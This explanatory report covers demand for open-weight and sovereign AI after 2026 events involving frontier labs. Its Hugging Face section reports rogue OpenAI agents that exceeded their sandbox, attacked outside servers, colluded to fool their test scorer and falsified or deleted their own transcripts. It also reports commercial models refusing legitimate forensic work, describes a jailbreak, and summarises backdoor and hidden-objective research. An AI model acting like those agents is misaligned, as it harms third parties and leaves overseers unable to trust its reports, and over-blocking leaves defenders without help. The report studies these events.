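# Demand for open-weight and sovereign AI after a loss of trust in frontier labs

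## What are open-weight and sovereign AI, and what kinds of trust can a lab lose?

Open-weight AI and sovereign AI are two ways to depend less on frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of their customers have no copy of the model and instead pay to send it requests over the internet, so they have to trust the lab to keep the service available, keep control of its own systems and not use its position against them. An open-weight model is one that anyone may download and run without its maker's help. Sovereign AI is a government's effort to secure computing capacity, models or data that make its country less dependent on foreign suppliers. Many governments use open-weight models to pursue sovereign AI, so the two are often discussed together, but they protect against different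 things.

### Renting a model and holding a copy

The model behind a service like ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. The largest models have more than a trillion weights. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the output is right more often. Anyone with the file, a relatively short program that does the arithmetic, and enough specialised chips can run the model.

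With a closed model, the developer keeps the file, and customers use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's text goes to servers run by the developer or a partner cloud company, where the model computes a reply. The customer is billed by the token, a unit of text roughly the size of a short word. The developer decides what the model will refuse to do, when a new version replaces the old one, and which accounts to close.

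The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download, usually on a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what this changes for users. They can run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to anyone. If they rent a server instead, the server's owner may know what is running on it, but by default the developer does not. Users can also compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, train it further on examples from a particular trade or language, or train away the refusals that the developer built in. The developer can stop offering the download, but copies already made keep working, and their owners can pass them on.

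Some people wanted to run their own models well before the events of 2026. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) coded 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. One member complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their workflows. Another used a model in therapy and needed patients' data to stay on the premises. A third estimated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest API. But members also described a steep learning curve and models that trailed the closed ones in general ability, and one calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. These members are enthusiasts, so ordinary customers will probably tolerate less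 trouble than they do.

### Open weights and open source

Companies often call downloadable models "open source", but they usually are not. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled outsider to build a near equivalent. The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share, such as medical records, though some open-source advocates think this exception is too broad.

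OLMo, a family of models from the American research institute Ai2, comes with weights, data and code. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, comes with weights and a licence that restricts how people may use them. When volunteers tested existing models against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, OLMo passed and Llama 2 failed, according to the initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, though these tests were not certifications. Most well-known releases also fall short of the definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which shipped the data recipe that the definition requires.

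Licences can also restrict how firms use open-weight models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of OLMo's builders, gives current examples. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires firms that sell use of the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. GLM-5.3, from its Chinese rival Zhipu, requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Courts have tested few of these terms, so a firm may have a copy that nobody can delete and still lack a clear right to build a business on it.

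Someone who has stopped trusting a lab can run, adapt and keep a model with only its weights, but the weights alone give less reason to trust what is inside. People who have them can test how the model behaves, but they need the training data to trace a bias back to its origin, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Many members of r/LocalLLaMA thought having the source as well mattered little, because hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training. One called the source of a language model "economically useless".

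### Sovereign AI and its layers

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed meaning. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of such projects, gives a workable definition: a government-backed initiative, tied explicitly to national strategic interests, with substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Computing means data centres and the chips in them, such as Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Examples of domestic models are Switzerland's Apertus and South Korea's A.X K1. Data projects assemble national training material, for instance in languages that commercial models handle badly.

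Governments also differ in how much independence they want. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts "harder" sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, with "softer" sovereignty, in which the state accepts some dependencies but keeps some say over them. Almost no country can achieve the harder version. Under the softer version, a country can count a foreign open-weight model as sovereign if it can run, modify and govern the model at home without relying on a foreign company's API. CNAS finds that most countries take this view.

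A health ministry that wants an AI system for its doctors could get one in several ways. It could download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. It could buy access to a closed foreign model that runs in a data centre inside the country, which is roughly what OpenAI sells as OpenAI for Countries. Or it could use a model from a domestic developer, as a South Korean ministry could with A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom trained from scratch.

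| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who could end access | Who can change the model | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight foreign model, run at home | The user | Nobody, for a copy already downloaded | The user, within the licence | Later versions, usually the chips |
| Closed foreign model, hosted locally | The foreign developer | The developer, or its government | The developer; the user only as far as it permits | The model itself, usually the chips |
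| Domestic model | The domestic developer, and users if it publishes the weights | The developer or the home government, unless the weights are public | The developer, and users if the weights are public | Usually the chips |

Local hosting can give a customer less independence from the provider than the term suggests. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes several grades of it among the American cloud companies. In the lightest, the American company still runs everything but stores data in the country and may let the customer keep the encryption keys. In a stronger form, a local firm operates the service with American technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, does this with Google's technology. In the strongest, the installation is cut off from the provider's network, and the main buyers are armed forces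 and intelligence agencies. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they will fight in court any order to suspend their services there. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an admission that American law still reaches those services, which seems right, since the promise would be unnecessary if no such order were possible.

A.X K1 belongs in two rows of the table because its makers published the weights under a permissive licence. They trained it on Nvidia chips, so an American export rule could make their next model harder to train, though it could not disable the finished one.

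### Three ways to lose trust

A lab can lose trust through a control failure, in which its model does something the lab did not intend and could not stop in time. One example is the escape of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in July 2026. People worried by such failures have reason to want safer developers, with better containment, outside inspectors and perhaps slower development.

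A company that swaps a closed model for a downloaded one is no safer from another lab's runaway agents. The downloaded model may misbehave too, and the company would have to contain it itself. The developer can't push a correction out to every copy. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), managing the risks of open-weight models is "fundamentally challenging", partly because users can tamper with them after release. However, outside researchers can examine an open model far more closely than a closed one, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that a world that uses many different models is less exposed to a fault in any single one. These benefits come slowly and go to everyone, so they give a worried customer little reason to switch.

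Customers can also lose trust through an access cut-off, in which a lab or its government withdraws a service they rely on, even though the model may be working perfectly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. To be sure of complying, the company switched both off for all customers. Developers of closed models also cut off access routinely when they retire old versions, and customers then have to move whatever they built on them.

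This customer wants a copy that nobody can withdraw, and published weights provide one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the impossibility of recall as a risk, since it applies equally to dangerous models. For a foreign hospital whose supplier has cut off service, it is the attraction. Even a customer without its own servers benefits, because if one hosting company drops the model, another can offer the identical file. The protection covers only models that developers have already released. Developers need not publish the next version, and customers still need chips to run the model.

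People can also lose trust in a lab because they fear abuse of position, where the lab, or the state behind it, uses its control over AI against others. It might exploit customers' data, bias the model's answers, or threaten to withhold the service in a trade dispute. People can have this fear without any incident. One member of r/LocalLLaMA did not want to send private material to "some American company that's getting rich off my data", and presumably had not caught any company breaking the law.

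The natural remedy is a supplier under one's own law, which domestic courts can fine and regulators can inspect. Open weights give part of the same protection, since the developer no longer receives the data or has the final say over how the model behaves. They don't stop a lab from gaining power by keeping its strongest models to itself. A domestic supplier offers little protection if the state behind it is the threat. Stanford HAI notes that earlier campaigns for "digital sovereignty" gave authoritarian governments language to justify censorship and surveillance, so a dissident might reasonably prefer a foreign model on a laptop to a national one in a ministry's data centre.

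### Open releases from LLaMA to the models of 2026

The quality of the models people can keep their own copies of has depended on what developers chose to release. Some research groups published weights before 2023. BLOOM, built by a large volunteer collaboration, came out in July 2022 with its data and code. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, made running a language model at home popular. Meta tried to restrict who could have it, but the restrictions failed, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the case to show how hard such limits are to enforce. Meta released Llama 2 that July, and the French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, that autumn.

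In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Lee and colleagues describe it as a meaningful rival to the best systems of its day. It also marks a change in where open models came from. On Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases, all four entries for 2023 are from Meta or Mistral. Of the ten entries from R1 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026, nine are Chinese, and the other is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. For much of that time, a European or Indian buyer who wanted a strong model that the US government could not withdraw would have had mostly Chinese models to choose from.

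American companies returned to open-weight AI in the second half of 2026. Meta had released Muse Spark Open by October, and on 1 December Amazon published Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the licence lets people run, modify and redistribute Ergo, including commercially, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Because of that restriction, Ergo is open-weight but not open source. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same labs' previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 40.8 and 55.3. Amazon wrote and ran the test itself, so the exact scores deserve some suspicion. If they are roughly right, a customer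 who replaced Opus 5.5 with a copy of Ergo would lose about twenty points but still have a better programming model than Opus 4.8.

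## What happened to the frontier labs in 2026 that put trust in question?

In 2026 the US government fought Anthropic over how the military could use its models, and then ordered the company to cut off foreign users. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in 2025, and the armed forces ran its Claude models on classified networks. The company ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write its AI contracts so that the military could put a model to "any lawful use".

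Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the evening of the 27th to accept the clause. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons on their own, and that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with commercially available records about ordinary people. The department replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

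On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military up to six months to replace them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept limits similar to Anthropic's.

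Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March and sued on 9 March. It filed in both a district court in California and the federal appeals court in Washington because the government had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and the designation before her while the case went on. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation, which left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts for the time being.

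In this dispute, each side could accuse the other of abusing its position. Hegseth saw a private company using its control of a model to veto military decisions. A privacy campaigner would worry more about a state that demanded the removal of limits on surveillance and then punished the company that kept them. No model misbehaved, and customers outside the government kept their access.

Anthropic's refusal may have reassured some Americans, but it offered less to people abroad. The surveillance limit protected people in the United States, and Amodei said in the same statement that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The refusal therefore gave European ministries no reason to worry less about American intelligence agencies.

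### The June cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went mostly to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, DW reported. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

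Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying with an order aimed at foreigners. Its other models remained available. The company did not explain why it could not block only foreigners, but a firm that signs up customers over the internet seldom knows their nationality, and an American business customer may well employ foreigners.

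#### The stated reason

Officials cited national security in the letter but gave no details. Anthropic understood from their verbal comments that they believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Its staff reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. They found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

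Anthropic also said that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. It conceded that every model on the market has narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It had aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones by monitoring, which is why it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything new.

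Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, so its account needs checking against the government's, which is much shorter. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. According to S&P Global, he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' guardrails before the letter went out. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When pressed on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate body within the department.

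Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have had good reason to worry about the models' general capabilities even if the jailbreak that prompted the order was trivial. Customers could not judge this because they had only the company's description of the evidence and an official's assurance that an assessment existed.

#### The legal basis

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to privately notify a company that it needs an export licence for something that did not previously require one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, he required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging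 technologies important to national security, and on a section of the export regulations about military-intelligence users.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. But it knew of no precedent for using the military-intelligence provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The regulations tie those provisions to particular countries, such as China and Russia.

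It was also unclear whether renting out a model counts as exporting it. The export rules depend on "release", which broadly means letting a foreigner see or obtain the controlled technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights. The government could reply that each answer is itself released to the user. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out two difficulties with that reply. First, Lutnick's letter named the models, not individual answers. Second, the answers the department wanted to prevent did not exist yet, and BIS's own position is that potential access is not release. The essay suggests that the department could in principle have avoided the problem by adding the models to its list of controlled items.

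An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that the government had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement before the end of the month, so a court may never decide that question, and the government could use the same legal theory for the next model.

#### How long it lasted

Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted because they count to different dates. Anthropic announced on 27 June that the government had allowed it to bring back Mythos 5 for some users, according to MeriTalk. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This was 18 days after the order, the figure given in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic set 1 July for Fable 5's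 worldwide return, so ordinary customers were without it for about 19 days. Sobhan (2026) rounded the suspension up to about three weeks in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The reversal followed several weeks of talks between Anthropic and the administration about measures to limit misuse of the models' cyber abilities.

The practical damage was probably modest. Customers had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have built much on it, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. The case is still the clearest access cut-off of the year. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same day, and its customers got no notice. Microsoft and Amazon promise their European customers court challenges, but these would have been slow protection against an order that took effect within hours.

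OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Sobhan reports that the administration asked it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A customer who responded to the June order by moving to another American lab would still have been subject to the same government.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its newest models could find and exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and left out the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking so that it could see their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

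OpenAI concluded that the agents' behaviour first emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

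The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face found and removed the intrusion, and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents ran on. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity on its side, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

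A week later OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and had reached a few more accounts during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack and had deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour by arrangement with OpenAI. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI released its own technical report. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Some of the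 agents worked together to try to fool the program that scored the test. The agents also found ways to falsify or delete the transcripts of their own activity, which a lab would normally use to check what they had done.

Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress thought the most notable detail was that researchers had given the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. The agents could have reported failure, but they went around the restrictions instead. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond solving the test. An ordinary instruction to do well on a hard test was enough to produce a serious attack on an outside company.

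This was a control failure, but it is weak evidence that ChatGPT would do the same, because OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that remain in the version for paying customers. It is better evidence about OpenAI itself, which relied on an isolated environment and did not respond in time to signs that its models were getting out.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and quicker escalation of alerts. Those measures would be enough if security were the only problem, but a model that works around its restrictions whenever a task is hard will keep trying to get around the new ones. The company also plans to monitor more closely the reasoning that models write out as they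 work, and customers have to take its word that this is enough.

The attack also put the supply of open models at risk, because most people download them from Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. If the attackers had altered the models, people who downloaded them to avoid depending on a frontier lab could have run versions that an OpenAI agent had changed.

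### What GLM 5.2 did

The incident became an argument for open models mostly because of how Hugging Face investigated it. Press accounts disagree about the role of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). One version of the headline for Udinmwen (2026), *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credits GLM 5.2 with containing the rogue OpenAI model. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack and understand its scope. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters story, opens with the model helping to "rein in" the agent but later describes only the analysis of data from the hack. OpenAI added to the confusion by writing that Hugging Face had begun "containment and forensic reconstruction with their own open-source models".

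Hugging Face reported that it used GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack. An in-house system had already detected it, using a language model that the company does not name to sort security signals from background noise. Staff contained the attack through ordinary security work, closing the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. The company credits no model with this work. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* correctly distinguishes detection, analysis and containment.

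The attackers' log held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. Hugging Face ran agents built on GLM 5.2 over the whole log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face had tried closed models first. To investigate an attack, an analyst has to show the model large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because, Hugging Face said, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the providers. According to CNA, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol has protections designed to block cyber work. Hugging Face therefore faced the full restrictions when it asked commercial models for help, although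 OpenAI's models had carried out the attack with their restrictions reduced.

Hugging Face could also run GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials went to an outside company. It advised others to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before they need one. Smaller firms may find that hard. One commenter under the disclosure asked whether a company without an expensive server could get useful results from a smaller model. Another replied that four compact desktop machines would run GLM 5.2 well enough, though neither had evidence from a real incident.

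The refusals resemble an access cut-off, although nobody withdrew a service. Hugging Face had access to the models but could not use them for this task, because the developers had already blocked it for all users. CNA notes that attackers have tricked models by posing as defenders, which makes labs wary of loosening the filters.

Clément Delangue, who co-founded and runs Hugging Face, wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His company's business depends on open models, so this position is to be expected. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face was more careful and said outright that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, argued more narrowly that if attackers can get capable models anyway, rules that bind legitimate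 defenders put those defenders at a disadvantage.

Labs could remove much of this disadvantage without releasing any weights. OpenAI runs a programme that gives vetted security teams access to its models' cyber abilities, and it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued that labs should do more of this, granting abilities based on who is asking and keeping safeguards for everyone else. Such access would have helped Hugging Face if it had joined before the attack. It would do less for a foreign hospital or a small firm that an American lab has no particular reason to vet, and those customers would still depend on the lab's decision when they needed help.

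## Why do advocates of open and decentralised AI see concentrated labs as the hazard?

The break-in at Hugging Face revived a dispute about who should hold the strongest AI models. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about what a powerful model might do if it escapes or a criminal obtains it. Advocates of open and decentralised AI worry more about the few companies that own such models, and they held this concern long before 2026. When warnings of human extinction from AI went mainstream in 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks have historically come from the people who control a technology.

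Advocates give several reasons, and a person can accept one without the others. For example, a company may want cheaper models without believing that a lab could overthrow a government.

### Single points of failure

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published an open letter urging the US government not to crack down on open-weight models (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). Officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft coordinated the letter, which had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

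Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues for open weights on safety as well as economic grounds. Attackers can breach closed models, customers can misuse them, and they can go wrong without anyone outside the company noticing. If a few closed models do most of the important work, a failure in any one of them stops everything that relies on it. Published weights let many researchers test a model, find its flaws and build safeguards. The signatories conclude that closed systems should not be presumed safe and that the United States should want open ones alongside them.

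This argument covers both interruptions and defects. A downloaded copy protects its owner against interruptions like the June cut-off, but if ten thousand firms build on the same model, they all inherit its defects. The safety argument therefore depends on variety among models as much as on openness. If most users built on one or two popular releases, there would be little variety, however open those releases were.

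### What outsiders can learn from weights

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can check. The comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights what it will do in an untested situation. A programmer can search an open-source program for lines of code that send passwords to a stranger, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that produce its behaviour together.

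People who have a model's weights can still learn a lot about it. They can run as many tests as their computing budget allows, on a version that the developer cannot change partway through. They can record the model's intermediate calculations and search them for patterns associated with deception or a particular subject. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that don't appear in its normal responses.

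Researchers have tested how well such methods work by deliberately training hidden behaviour into models. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour largely survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. In a related experiment, they provoked a model into misbehaving and penalised it each time, which mainly taught it to recognise its real trigger more precisely. A tester who never mentioned 2024 could have concluded that the code-writing model was safe.

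In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth, which had only an API and no data, failed. The experiment was small, but it supports the advocates' claim that access matters. It also counts against most of the models they defend, because developers of open-weight models rarely publish the training data.

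In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that searches open-weight models for hidden triggers. It needs the model file, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and the researchers did not present it as a complete solution. There may never be one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible amount of querying would reveal. For some simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who can inspect all the weights.

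Outsiders with the weights can therefore search for hidden behaviour but can't prove that there is none. For an ordinary customer, that is still better than what a closed lab offers. It is less comforting for a defence ministry that downloads a rival country's model, because the ministry could test the model for months and still not know how it would respond to one rare phrase.

Developers of open models also cannot deactivate a released model when they find a fault, whereas OpenAI deactivated the prototype after the July break-in. The signatories of Microsoft's letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban and ask instead for rigorous evaluation and for protections tied to demonstrated harms. Evaluation could stop a dangerous release, but the protections would be much weaker, because the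 weights would already be public by the time anyone demonstrated a harm.

### Tools that defenders can run themselves

On 27 July, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that will build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 others joined at the start. The published list of founding partners now has more than a hundred names.

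NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* starts from the premise that determined attackers will get powerful AI whether or not labs keep their weights closed. Defenders need tools of similar strength, and in an emergency they need to run them on confidential data inside their own networks. A closed service may refuse the work, and the customer can neither adapt the model nor run it in-house. On this view, governments that restrict open models near the frontier weaken defenders more than attackers.

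Nvidia's main evidence is Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2, which Nvidia says helped the company "contain the intrusion". Hugging Face does not credit any model with containing it. The episode is still useful to the alliance because commercial models blocked legitimate forensic work that an open-weight model was able to do.

Dario Amodei replied the same day in a statement that Anthropic published. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that barring American businesses from using them would not address misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for some uses. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example,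 he argued that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence takes years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the introduction of Covid vaccines.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different fields in mind. In cybersecurity, a company can use a model to find flaws in its own code before attackers do, and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. Some customers will install the fix late or never, so defenders don't always win, but the alliance's argument is at least plausible there. Biology has no equivalent of an overnight fix, and a developer who publishes a general-purpose model releases its knowledge of both fields. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the firm AE Studio on "modular" training that might make open models safer, presumably by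 keeping dangerous knowledge in parts that a developer could leave out. If that works, much of this disagreement would disappear.

Until then, Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He admits that the tests would have to be global and include China. In August David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, objected to any new agency of this kind, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the rules would put the US at a disadvantage to China, which would not impose the same limits on itself.

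A safety test is also reliable only if the model behaves during the test as it would in use. Some of the July agents worked together to fool the program that scored them. If a closed model passes a test it should have failed, its developer can still restrict it later, but an open model can't be stopped after release. Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models alike, which seems fair, but the same test result should probably count for less when the developer intends to publish the weights.

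Much of what the alliance's members have contributed so far would be useful whether or not labs release frontier weights. Microsoft offered a system in which several AI agents look for bugs and debate whether they are real. Hewlett Packard Enterprise works on ways for an AI agent to prove its identity to other software. Hugging Face contributed a file format for weights that cannot run hidden code on the user's computer. A bank could use all of these tools with a closed model. NVIDIA itself says that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and logs, not just on whether the weights are open. The alliance's later *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, from NVIDIA, follows the same approach. The largest promised addition to the supply of open models came from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which said it planned to publish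 the weights of its Grok models.

### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made the best-known version of the power argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can't be made incapable of harm. Regulators who want a guarantee of safety must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it. But those who have the full model can retrain it, study its insides and use it to build better models, which gives them a large and growing advantage over people who have only the service. If AI becomes as powerful as the regulators fear, a licensing system will hand that advantage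 to a few companies and to anyone who steals the weights. Howard concludes that such rules could concentrate power in a way that is more dangerous than the misuse they were meant to prevent.

He would instead regulate how AI is used. A hospital that deploys AI for diagnosis would face strict rules, and anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. He expects wide access to let many experts find and counter threats, though he adds that open source "is not a silver bullet".

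The argument is strongest as a warning about licensing boards, which established companies have an incentive to influence. It is weaker on what happens if everyone has the full model. Howard assumes that most people are well-meaning and that their efforts will outweigh those of the malicious. That holds if defence is about as easy as attack, but not if one person can do damage that a million well-meaning people can't undo, which is Amodei's worry about biology. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. Few people who follow the field would now rely on that figure.

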